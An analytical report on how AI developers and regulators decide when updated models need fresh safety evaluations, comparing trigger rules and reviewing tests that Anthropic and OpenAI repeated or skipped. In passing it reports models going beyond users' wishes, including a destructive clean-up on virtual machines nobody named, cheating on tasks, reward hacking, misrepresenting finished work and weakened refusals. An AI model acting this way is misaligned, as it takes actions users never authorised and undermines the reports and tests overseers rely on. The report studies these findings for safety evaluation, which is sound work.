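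Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, dangerous misbehaviour by the model, and the automation of research. A similar duty, with a 30-day deadline, applies to internal models whose risks significantly exceed those already analysed.

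Under the old policy, a model that was "notably more capable" had to go through a full round of tests. The new policy instead requires a published analysis when a model is "significantly more capable". The analysis has to discuss how the new model changes the earlier assessment of risk, and it would be hard to do this well without new tests. But the policy no longer specifies what kind of testing a given degree of improvement requires.

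Anthropic's policy also gives no number for "significantly". That is understandable given the problems with effective compute, and it lets Anthropic respond to a worrying gain in one field that an average would hide. But it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because two careful people could apply the 4× rule to the same curve and get roughly the same answer, yet might disagree about "significantly" even with all the data.

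The consequences of a trigger can influence the person who applies it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports one argument for the rewrite, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would bring burdensome safeguards or even a pause. A milder version of this argument applies to retesting, because finding a model "significantly more capable" means more work just before a release.

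### OpenAI's "plausible chance"

OpenAI looks at the danger level an update might reach instead of comparing it with the previous model. Version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, covers any new or updated release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a level whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. A Safeguards Report sets out the possible routes to severe harm and the protections against each. Every covered model goes through automated capability tests before release, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

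OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is one that learns from a larger model's answers. OpenAI adds in a footnote that a model fine-tuned from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly.

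The presumption is thus that the old findings still hold after an update. The word "unexpectedly" is awkward because a developer learns of an unexpected gain by testing, but under this rule a model needs such a gain to come within the scope of the tests. In practice OpenAI can watch ordinary benchmarks during training and investigate when one of them jumps, but it could still miss a gain in a field that those benchmarks don't cover.

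Tying the trigger to danger levels is useful because it focuses attention on how close the model is to serious harm. A weak model could improve tenfold and remain harmless, while a small improvement could make a strong one dangerous. But the rule is less useful for a model that has already crossed the High threshold. Suppose a Safeguards Report covers High capability in biology, and an update stays at High. The update's capability level introduces no new risk, even if the update is also easier to jailbreak.

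OpenAI partly addresses this. It commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, and it also applies its framework to significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights. But someone has to find that evidence first, and the rule on incremental updates mentions only capability.

OpenAI may since have changed these rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the background, which was the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the Critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules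 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused two weeks of "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning. This kind of training produces interim updates, so OpenAI was by then treating post-training as a possible danger before any release. In November, OpenAI was still rating GPT-6.2 by the High and Critical levels.

### Google DeepMind drops its numbers

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's later rule allowed less growth in compute between tests but more time.

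The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework distinguishes new models from updates. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first external release, and assesses a later version again only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both replaced numerical criteria with words like "significantly" and "materially". Some of this may be backsliding, but the numbers were less objective than they looked once most of the progress came from post-training, where nobody could measure effective compute properly. The loss of the calendar rule is harder to justify, since a date needs no measurement. Anthropic kept one through its Risk Reports, but Google DeepMind's release-based rule has no equivalent.

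### In Europe, one model from pre-training onwards

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and that everything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model.

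Under this reading, an interim update is never a new model. A developer could release five updates over a year, each with a new version number, and the Commission would still count them as one model. This avoids arguments about names, but it makes the answer depend on whether there was a new pre-training run, which OpenAI, for one, has mostly not confirmed publicly. Regulators can ask for that information, but users and outside researchers usually have to guess.

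An update that doesn't count as a new model is still subject to scrutiny, because the provider's duties last as long as the model does. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets out the details. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, such as further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities.

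The mention of propensities matters because behaviour evaluations measure them. Most of the other triggers apply only when a model's capabilities increase. Under the Code, an update that makes a model much more likely to deceive could require a new report even if the model is no more capable. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the update. Otherwise, it has a reasonable time to do so after learning of the problem.

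The Code also requires signatories to send an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months. A signatory can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already been through the full process.

To use the exception for similarly safe models, the company needs a reference model that it knows well and has reason to consider safe. The new model must score no higher than the reference on light-touch benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different route to harm. The company must also be unaware of any difference between the two, for example in design, propensities or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. It can then skip some work, such as bringing in independent outside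 evaluators.

This suits a smaller or cheaper model that does nothing its predecessor couldn't. It is less reassuring about behaviour, because the benchmarks measure capability and the rest depends on what the company knows. A company that has barely tested the new model's behaviour will know of few differences. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a template framework for the Code with separate headings for similarly safe models and for updates to the Model Report. Companies that follow it have to explain how they handle such cases.

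### When someone else does the training

Many updates come from companies that train an existing model further for their own purposes. Treating each of them as the provider of a new model would burden thousands of small firms, so the Commission set a test based on compute. As a rough guide, an outside company becomes a provider when its modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

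If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff for a modification is 10²⁵. If a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A company that becomes a new provider this way is responsible only for its modification, not for the whole model. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the cutoff.

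The one-third compute test is a sensible measure of how much someone has invested in a model, but a poor measure of safety. Qi and colleagues eroded Llama-2's refusals by fine-tuning it with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. No compute threshold high enough to spare small firms would catch that. The test determines who takes on a provider's legal duties, and a result below one third is not evidence that the model still behaves as it did before the change.

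### "Substantially modified" in American state law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The Act doesn't define "substantially modified" and lets large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, set the threshold themselves. They must publish a framework on catastrophic risks that explains how they determine when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

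OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. When it announced the document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the continuing foundation of its approach. Anthropic (2026) also separates its legal duties from its voluntary ones, explaining in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it handles requirements such as SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. Anyone judging whether a company had to report an update therefore needs to read its legal framework as well as its better-known safety policy.

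New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's approach closely, so developers are likely to face the same question of what counts as a substantial change. Those that operate across the country will also need to check Illinois's SB 315. If the states' definitions differ, a company may find it simplest to apply the strictest one to every release.

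### Three invented updates

Concrete cases show how much the rules differ. A hypothetical developer has one flagship model, which has just been through a full assessment, and could make any of three updates to it.

In the first update, two months after the assessment, the developer fine-tunes the model on a few thousand conversations to make it warmer, and its benchmark scores don't change. In the second, the developer spends six months training the model on programming tasks with reinforcement learning, which makes it much better at coding. In the third, the developer pre-trains a new model from scratch on newer data. This training began long ago and ends two months after the assessment, and the new model scores no higher than the old one.

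| Rule | Tone fix | Six months of coding training | New pre-training, same scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: full assessment? | No | Yes, because of the calendar | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026: separate analysis? | No | If Anthropic finds it significantly more capable | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025: within the framework? | No | If it might reach a danger level not yet covered | Yes, as a frontier model |
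| Google DeepMind, May 2024: new evaluation? | No | Yes, after three months and again after six | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: new assessment? | No | Yes, if the gain is material | Yes |
| European Commission: new model? | No | No | Yes |
| EU Code: new or updated report? | Only if it undermines the case for safety | Yes, before release | Yes, perhaps with less work |
| California: transparency report? | Probably not | Depends on the developer's definition | Yes, if above 10²⁶ operations |

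The rules in the table differ least on the tone fix, and nearly all of them would let a developer release it without requiring a safety assessment. That may well be a mistake, because the experiment on warmth and the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that a change of tone can make a model more sycophantic without increasing its dangerous capabilities. The EU Code comes closest to requiring an assessment of such an update, but only if the harm is serious enough to affect the model's systemic risk.

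Most of the rules exist to prevent catastrophes, so it would be odd for them to require a new study of biological weapons because a chatbot had become friendlier. An update below these triggers may still need behaviour tests, but most of the triggers weren't designed to determine whether it does.

The coding update is clearly important, but the rules cover it for different reasons. Anthropic's old policy required a full assessment because six months had passed, even if the training had achieved nothing. OpenAI's example about incremental updates fits poorly, since a gain in coding would be significant but hardly unexpected. Its broader "plausible chance" test fits better, because a model that programs well may also be good at hacking and AI research. In Europe, the updated model counts as the same model but needs a new report, so a company will get its duties wrong if it considers only whether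 the model is new and not whether it needs a new assessment.

The rules disagree most about a new pre-training run. Effective compute depends on performance, so a model that scores the same as its predecessor has a gain of 1×, however much computing went into it, and a rule based on effective compute would register no change. But the developer has to train refusals and honesty into the new base model again, and the old behaviour results came from unrelated weights. The weak points may have moved too, since attacks that worked on one generation of Gemma rarely worked on another. A rule based on how the developer made the model works better here, although it would also treat a harmless replacement as a major event.

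### Small updates that add up

If a threshold applies only to single updates, a developer can stay below it with every release while the combined changes far exceed it. This can happen without any intent to evade the threshold, because frequent small releases are a normal way to develop software, and each may look too minor to justify weeks of testing.

Suppose every update adds 1.5× in effective compute, and the trigger is 4×. If the developer compares each version with the one just before it, the gain is always 1.5× and the trigger never applies. If the developer compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, the gains multiply:

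| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last fully assessed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 1.5× | 2.25× |
| 3 | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| 4 | 1.5× | 5.1× |

With the fixed reference, the fourth update needs a full assessment. Anthropic's 2025 rule uses a fixed reference, and that choice matters at least as much as the choice of 4×. A developer that uses a fixed reference will eventually have to test even if its threshold is looser, whereas a moving reference might never require a test, even with a strict threshold.

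Anthropic's later wording is less clear-cut. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic compared a new model with those in its most recent Risk Report, so the baseline stayed the same until the next report. By version 3.4, it compared a new model with every model whose relevant risks it had analysed publicly, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere. If Anthropic includes such an analysis in the system card for each small update, each update becomes part of the baseline for the next. This is a problem if each analysis relies mainly on the model's similarity to the last one instead of measuring afresh how dangerous it is.

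OpenAI's rule avoids the problem in principle because its danger levels are fixed, so ten small steps towards High count the same as one large one. In practice, someone has to judge before each release whether the model now has a plausible chance of reaching High. If they reason that the last version was below High and this update is small, they are again comparing the model with the previous version. OpenAI also promises "periodic deeper dives" to check its automated tests, but sets no interval for them.

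California's law explicitly counts compute from the original training and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train would exceed the threshold after six updates of 2 × 10²⁴ each, with a total of 1.02 × 10²⁶. The law would then cover the model, but whether the sixth update is a substantial modification would still depend on the developer's framework.

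The Commission's one-third test has a similar gap when different companies modify a model in turn. One company could modify a model using 20% of the original training compute, and a second could modify the result using the same amount. Together they would have used 40%, but neither would have passed one third on its own.

The usual remedy is to repeat assessments at fixed intervals, which works even when nobody can measure how much a model has improved. But at OpenAI's recent pace of about one release every 17 days, a six-month interval would mean ten or eleven releases between assessments, although spread over several lines of models. A shorter interval would reduce that number, but Anthropic's experience with three months suggests that it can also make the tests worse.

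Reporting on a schedule can also miss versions entirely. Anthropic's Risk Report must cover the models in public use on a chosen date. Reports can be up to six months apart, so Anthropic could release an update shortly after one date and replace it before the next, and the policy wouldn't require either report to cover it. The update's system card might then be the only public account of its risks.

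This arithmetic doesn't help with behaviour, because hardly anyone has set a threshold for it. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 3% of difficult prompts, and each update adds half a percentage point. Each increase could be mistaken for ordinary variation between test runs, but after six updates the rate has doubled to 6%. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version, as well as the previous one, would reveal the change without a new policy or a better measure of effective compute. The developer would only need to keep the older version available and include it in the tests.

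## Choosing which evaluations to repeat

Triggers rarely specify which tests the developer should run on the new weights, so someone has to decide what to do about each earlier evaluation, whether or not the update meets a trigger.

The developer can repeat a test in full, with the same questions, languages and number of attempts. It can run a shortened repeat, which is either part of the test or another test of the same thing that takes fewer resources. Or it can apply the old result to the updated model without retesting.

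Before the July release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for jailbreaks, and five outside organisations tested the flagship model, Sol. Few developers could repeat all of this testing for an update four weeks later.

To apply an earlier result to the new weights, the developer needs a premise that links them to the old ones, for example that nothing in the latest training could have improved the model's hacking ability. The premise should be specific enough that a practical test could prove it wrong. A developer that repeats only part of an evaluation needs the same kind of argument for whatever it leaves out. If it tests only in English, for instance, it is assuming that the results in other languages would be similar.

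### Behaviour tests in OpenAI's August update

OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 is a good example because OpenAI gives a reason for most of the dangerous-capability tests it skipped. It repeated most of the behaviour tests that matter for ordinary chat, including those for forbidden content in text and images, long conversations about mental health, jailbreaks, planted instructions, medical answers and factual errors. It also published its first dedicated tests of how models treat users under 18. This selection suits an update that replaced the default chat model, and one of the repeated tests revealed the regression on self-harm.

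Some of the repeated evaluations covered less than they appear to. In July, OpenAI published two scores for Sol's resistance to planted instructions, 1.000 for attacks through connected services and 0.910 for attacks through search and function calls. In August, it published only a score for connected services, which was again 1.000. That test is so easy for recent models that it would reveal only a fairly large decline in resistance.

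OpenAI also dropped a measure of whether Sol wrongly refuses harmless biology questions. In July, Sol avoided this mistake 98.9% of the time. The August version gave more safe responses to biology prompts with both peaceful and harmful uses, but without an August figure for wrongful refusals, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or was just refusing more often.

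The largest omission is alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its users and developer intend. In OpenAI's July tests, Sol went beyond its users' wishes more often than GPT-5.5 when working as a coding agent. In one case, it ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that the user hadn't named. OpenAI reports no such tests for August. Skipping the coding tests is fairly reasonable because the coding tool Codex kept the July version. But OpenAI also tested ChatGPT conversations in July, and predicted from them that Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. It gives no reason to assume that this still holds for the August version.

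### A biology test that could not change the rating

OpenAI uses four biology tests for the High level, at which a model could help a novice make a known threat. It ran all four again in August, and both models scored above the warning line on three. On the fourth, which asks models to fix faulty laboratory protocols, Sol scored 44.14%, compared with 43.5% in July and a warning line of 54%. These results were unlikely to change any decision, because OpenAI already treated the July models as High and would hardly have removed safeguards over a slightly lower score.

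Three other tests concern the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat. These matter more for an update because a Critical rating would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI ran two of the three.

| Test for the Critical level | Sol, July | Sol, August | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one protein in five that binds to its target | 7.6% | 5.27% | 30% |
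| Design DNA that beats a free design program | 13.7% | 12.55% | 90% |
| Predict how well altered virus shells will assemble | 0.529 | Not run | 0.600 |

The third test uses adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that carry genes in gene therapy. Its score is the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements. OpenAI skipped this test because it couldn't change the rating. A model counts as Critical only if it scores above the line on at least two of the three tests, and this model had already scored below it on the other two.

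The arithmetic is correct, and this is the strongest of OpenAI's reasons because it relies on new measurements. But it depends on an unstated assumption that a majority of the three results should decide the question, even though each measures a different skill. A model might be good enough at designing virus shells to worry a biologist but poor at designing DNA. If experts concluded that one of these skills was enough to remove the main obstacle to a new weapon, a score above the threshold for that skill should count on its own, and OpenAI would need the missing result.

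OpenAI also skipped the test on which Sol had come closest to the warning score. In July, Sol reached 88% of that score on the virus shells, compared with 25% on the proteins and 15% on the DNA. A rise above the warning score of 0.600 was unlikely, since GPT-5.5 had scored 0.528 and Sol had barely improved on it. But unless the virus test costs much more to run, OpenAI could have run it first and skipped one of the others. Two results below the warning score would still have been enough to decide the rating, and OpenAI would have had a new measurement where the margin was smallest.

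OpenAI published scores for Sol on the two tests it did run, but not for Luna, the smaller model in the update. It still concludes that neither model is Critical. Unless OpenAI has unpublished results for Luna, it is assuming that a smaller model can't do better than Sol, and that assumption also needs an argument.

### Hacking tests on a slightly earlier model

OpenAI ran its hacking evaluations on near-final snapshots instead of the released weights. It justified this by saying that it had added no training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" after saving the snapshots.

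The unstated assumption is that a model gets better at hacking only through training meant to improve hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 provides evidence against this. Anthropic didn't train Opus 5 specifically for hacking, but the model was better at it than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, probably because it was more capable in general. But a near-final snapshot should differ much less from the final model than Opus 4.8 does from Opus 5, so the assumption may be close enough to the truth. Running one difficult hacking test on the final weights would check it. A clear rise over the snapshot's score would show that the assumption is wrong.

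OpenAI needed another assumption to keep rating the August models below Critical in hacking. Its test for that level, VulnLMP, gives a model days to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-protected software. In July, Sol found promising flaws but couldn't turn any of them into a complete working attack. The August card lists VulnLMP but reports no new result. OpenAI instead argues that the August models' measured capabilities are similar to those of their July counterparts.

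There is little published evidence for this similarity. Sol's score on a set of 63 hacking puzzles rose from 96.7% to 97.06%, but it was already so close to the maximum that it had little room to improve. The August version succeeded in 10 of 12 simulated network attacks, but OpenAI lists no July result for comparison.

OpenAI's July card shows why similar scores on short challenges aren't enough. OpenAI reports that the security company Irregular gave Sol and GPT-5.5 the same 22 short challenges. Both models solved all 22 at least once, with similar average success rates. But when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, but the gap suggests that long operations can reveal differences between models that don't show up in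 short challenges. A similar gap between the July and August versions of Sol would undermine OpenAI's argument.

### Self-improvement tests that OpenAI did not run

OpenAI ran none of its AI self-improvement tests in August, reasoning that Sol performed much like the July version on "several intelligence evaluations" and that the July version was below High. OpenAI doesn't name these evaluations or give their scores, and it mentions only Sol in its argument.

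OpenAI assumes here that general ability and the ability to do AI research rise together. They often do, but even a small update can improve one without the other. When Anthropic updated Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, the average number of problems solved on a hard set of 42 software tasks rose from 16.6 to 18.4. Yet the new version did worse on several AI research tasks. Its best speed-up of a low-level program fell from about 73× to 58×, and its best score on a reinforcement learning task fell from 0.625 to 0.425. Anthropic considers such drops normal variation, and lower scores on these tasks are less worrying than higher ones. But another update might raise research scores while general scores stay flat.

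A carried-over result also can't be more reliable than the original. In July, METR tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete by itself, but the model cheated so often that METR didn't consider the measurement robust. METR used other evidence to judge that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. The August rating relies on that July conclusion, so it has the same uncertainty.

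Running even one of July's five self-improvement tests would have been a reasonable check. The debugging test, which uses 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments, is probably the most relevant because it comes closest to work that would speed up AI research. A clear improvement on it would mean that the July result no longer applied. OpenAI could also have argued that a chat update is an unlikely tool for automating its research, but that is a claim about how people will use the model rather than what it can do.

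### A shortened set for Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic ran a shortened set of tests in nearly every field for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, although its policy required no new ones. OpenAI, by contrast, would later leave out whole categories. Anthropic expected the new version to behave much like Opus 4, and it used its alignment tests mainly to look for large, unexpected changes.

The single-request tests were only in English. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27%, and refused 0.08% of harmless ones. The unstated assumption is that behavior in other languages would change in a similar way. A drop in refusals of harmful requests in Hindi or Arabic, for example, would disprove this, and a few hundred prompts in several languages would be enough to catch a large drop.

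Anthropic tested Opus 4.1's alignment by having an auditor model hold simulated conversations with it. The auditor started from 290 scenarios and produced 1,160 transcripts, each 24 to 64 turns long. Another model scored the transcripts for deception, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and similar behaviour. Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

A sample of 1,160 conversations suits Anthropic's aim of detecting large changes but is less suitable for detecting rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurred in one conversation out of 1,000 on average, and the conversations were independent, there would be about a 31% chance that it appeared in none of the sample. The true chance could be higher because each scenario produced four similar conversations.

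The shortened set of evaluations still showed a change in reward hacking. Opus 4.1 did worse than the previous version on four of Anthropic's six measures and better on two. The average was the same for both versions, so the change was visible only in the separate results. Anthropic concluded from them that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

Retesting Opus 4 also exposed a mistake. Anthropic had reported that the model cheated on 5% of impossible coding tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 scored 18%, so comparing it with the published figure would have suggested that cheating had more than tripled, when it had barely changed. If Anthropic had skipped the test and carried the 5% over to Opus 4.1, it would have been relying on a figure that was already wrong for Opus 4.

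Anthropic ran only automated tests for dangerous capabilities on Opus 4.1. It held no trials with human participants and no sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It also dropped tests on which models already scored near the maximum, and focused on whether Opus 4.1 was approaching the danger level above the one its safeguards covered. Checking for the next level is a better use of limited time than confirming a level the safeguards already assume.

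Government partners tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic didn't ask them to test Opus 4.1 because it considered the improvements incremental and the earlier findings still relevant. The automated test results were consistent with incremental improvement. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4, and its biology results changed little. Anthropic's reasoning is sound as long as the automated tests are hard enough to reveal a big improvement, but the tests can't rule out a skill that only a human expert working with the model would notice.

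### Arguing from a stronger model

Developers can also rely on an earlier assessment of a stronger model. If the stronger model is below a dangerous level and the new one is weaker, the new one should be below that level too. OpenAI used this argument in July when it found Sol below the Critical level in hacking and applied the finding to the smaller Terra and Luna. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, uses the argument to justify a shorter set of biology tests.

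The stronger model in that case was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic hadn't opened to the general public. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological weapons. It judged Opus 4.8 no more capable than Mythos Preview, so it ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8. It also held no new sessions with chemical weapons experts, and treated the risk as "bounded" by their findings on Mythos Preview.

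The argument is valid if the new model is no better than the stronger model at any relevant task. Let *s*(*t*) be the stronger model's ability at task *t*, *n*(*t*) the new model's ability, and *d*(*t*) the dangerous level. If, for every relevant task, *n*(*t*) ≤ *s*(*t*) and *s*(*t*) < *d*(*t*), then *n*(*t*) < *d*(*t*).

Comparing average scores isn't enough, because a model with a lower average can still reach a dangerous level on one task. Suppose the stronger model scores 60 on each of two tasks, and the new one scores 40 and 75. The new model's average is lower, at 57.5, but if the dangerous level is 70, it has crossed that level on the second task.

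Skills really are uneven in this way. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview on most biology tests, such as a virology exam where the scores were 0.470 and 0.574. But there were two exceptions:

- In a test of designing DNA that gets past the screening at companies that make it, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten viruses and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributes the zero mostly to a grading script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.
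- In a test of ranking RNA sequences by how well they work, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Among the best 5% of sequences, though, Opus 4.8's ranking was no better than chance.

Anthropic judged that neither result meant a material increase in risk, which is plausible, especially for the second. But explaining away exceptions after seeing them is risky, because a developer that wants to release a model can usually find an explanation. The comparison would be more convincing if the developer decided in advance which tests count towards it.

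The argument was harder to make for Claude Opus 5 in July, when the stronger model was Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the virology exam, 0.59 against 0.56, and matched or beat it in every version of Anthropic's own test on virus shells. Anthropic still ranked Mythos 5 as the stronger model in biology, partly because of a small experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one.

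Mythos 5 ran the project once and delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran it twice. In one run it produced 17 unranked designs after it dropped the requirement to ignore the second target, and in the other it produced none. It got stuck checking its own work both times.

This is useful evidence because real research is more like a long project than an exam. But there were only three runs, and the weaker results came from an early snapshot instead of the released model. The failure was also more a bad habit than a lack of knowledge, so later training might fix it, perhaps in an update meant only to make the model finish its work faster. Anthropic would then have to drop this part of the argument, even if the model had learned no new biology.

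A tie with Mythos 5 would still support Anthropic's conclusion, since Mythos 5 was below the dangerous level. Opus 5 sometimes did better than Mythos 5, and how much that matters depends on how far below that level Mythos 5 was. A developer that relies on a comparison with a stronger model should therefore report that margin as well as the ranking.

Small models can also beat large ones. In July, Terra had the highest score of the three GPT-5.6 models on a biology test of practical laboratory know-how, and in August, Luna beat Sol on it. The test has only 60 questions, so each is worth 1.7 percentage points and these results may be due to chance. They are still a reason to give the smaller model at least a quick test in each field.

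The argument doesn't work for behaviour. A stronger model can usually do what a weaker one can, but it need not be more willing to lie, flatter or ignore instructions. Safer behaviour doesn't reliably accompany either greater or lesser capability:

- GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but went beyond its users' wishes more often.
- Claude Opus 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often.
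- Claude Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in biology, by Anthropic's ranking, and cooperated less with misuse.

Even the ranking of two related models can change with an update. In July, Luna responded safely to the most serious biology prompts 94.6% of the time and Sol 94.3%. In August, Luna did so 93.7% of the time and Sol 95.4%. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't support using one model's behaviour to predict another's. Anthropic ran extensive behaviour tests on both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 instead of relying on such predictions, and limited only some of its capability tests on them.

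Safeguards matter too, because they limit how people can use a model's abilities. Opus 5 has nearly the same hacking safeguards as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model for general use. But Anthropic now lets every Opus 5 user search source code for security flaws, which helps people who defend software. Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, but a user may get more help finding them in source code from Opus 5 than from a stronger model that blocks the request.

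Differences in access can invalidate the argument in the same way. A weaker model that anyone can use may create more risk than a stronger one that few people can use. Anthropic acknowledged this for Opus 4.8 and examined additional ways a widely available model could do harm, such as undermining decisions inside major governments.

### Tests too slow to repeat

Some evaluations take longer than the gap between releases. The slowest are trials in which people try to do laboratory work with a model's help. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised biology trial with 153 novices from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then, OpenAI alone had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so newer models had already replaced those used in the trial.

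No developer can run such a trial for every update, but it is the most direct measure of whether a novice gets dangerous help from a model. Exam questions can test what a model knows about fixing a failed experiment, but not whether a beginner would understand the advice, notice a mistake in it, or carry it out in the lab.

Whether an old trial still applies depends partly on its result. A finding that a model gave novices little help might no longer hold after one update that makes the model more capable, so it goes out of date much faster than a finding of substantial help. If the trial found substantial help, a stronger successor would probably provide it too, and the developer should keep its safeguards.

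To keep using a trial's result after updates, a developer can run a fast, automated laboratory test on the model from the trial and then on each update. If the scores stay about the same, the developer can apply the trial's result to the update with some confidence. If they rise clearly, the trial was run on a weaker model, and the developer should assume more risk until it runs a new trial. This works only if the fast test still has room for higher scores. In July, OpenAI suspected that two of its four tests for the High level had reached their limits.

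OpenAI handled this uncertainty cautiously in July. It considered earlier laboratory studies together with its automated tests and treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, noting that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. If this classification is too cautious, some legitimate users face unnecessary restrictions, but wrongly assuming that a model is safe could be far worse.

Developers can reuse some slow measurements after a model's weights change because those measurements describe only people. The 36.4% human baseline on one of OpenAI's laboratory tests comes from 12 independent experts, and Anthropic compares its models on the RNA test with 57 people who have taken it since 2018. But when people work with a model, their results depend on that model, so the developer can't reuse them as freely.

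Outside testers and experts who look for dangerous uses also take a long time, though less than a trial does. For a model that doesn't advance the frontier, Anthropic may leave out trials because they are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". This standard is sensible if quicker tests come first and the developer decides beforehand which scores would make it run the slower ones. The developer should also start new trials on a schedule, instead of waiting for a release that seems important enough.

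### From the training change to the tests

Every update should go through a minimum set of tests, whatever its purpose. The set should include tests of refusals and honesty, because even harmless training can damage them. It should also include at least one difficult automated test in each of biology, hacking and AI research, since these skills can improve without training aimed at them. The tests should be run on both the released weights and the reference version.

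The table lists which evaluations to add for each kind of change and which results from slow or expensive evaluations a developer can reasonably carry over. These are judgements based on the cases above, not an industry standard.

| Training change | Repeat in full | Can carry over | Stop relying on the old result if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer or more conversational tone | Sycophancy, agreement with delusions, long conversations about self-harm, factual errors | Human trials, long hacking tests | Any automated capability score clearly rises |
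| Better refusals or resistance to jailbreaks | Every refusal category, wrongly refused harmless requests, ordinary usefulness | Human trials, long hacking tests | Capability scores rise even when refusals count as correct |
| Closer instruction-following | Harmful system prompts, planted instructions, actions the user didn't ask for | Human trials in biology | Biology scores rise |
| Reinforcement learning on coding or tool use | Hacking, AI self-improvement, reward hacking, behaviour in chat and as an agent | Human trials in biology | Biology scores rise |
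| Scientific or medical data | All automated biology and chemistry tests, especially for the next danger level, and refusals in those fields | Long hacking tests | Hacking scores rise |
| Broad training in reasoning | All automated capability tests and all behaviour tests | Human trials, for a short time | A linked fast test rises or reaches its limit |
| Smaller model trained on a larger one's answers | All behaviour tests, and automated capability tests in every field | The larger model's results from slow capability tests | The smaller model does better on a relevant test, or has weaker safeguards or wider access |
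| New pre-training run | Everything, including slow tests where possible | Scores of human experts working without a model | The test's questions or conditions change |

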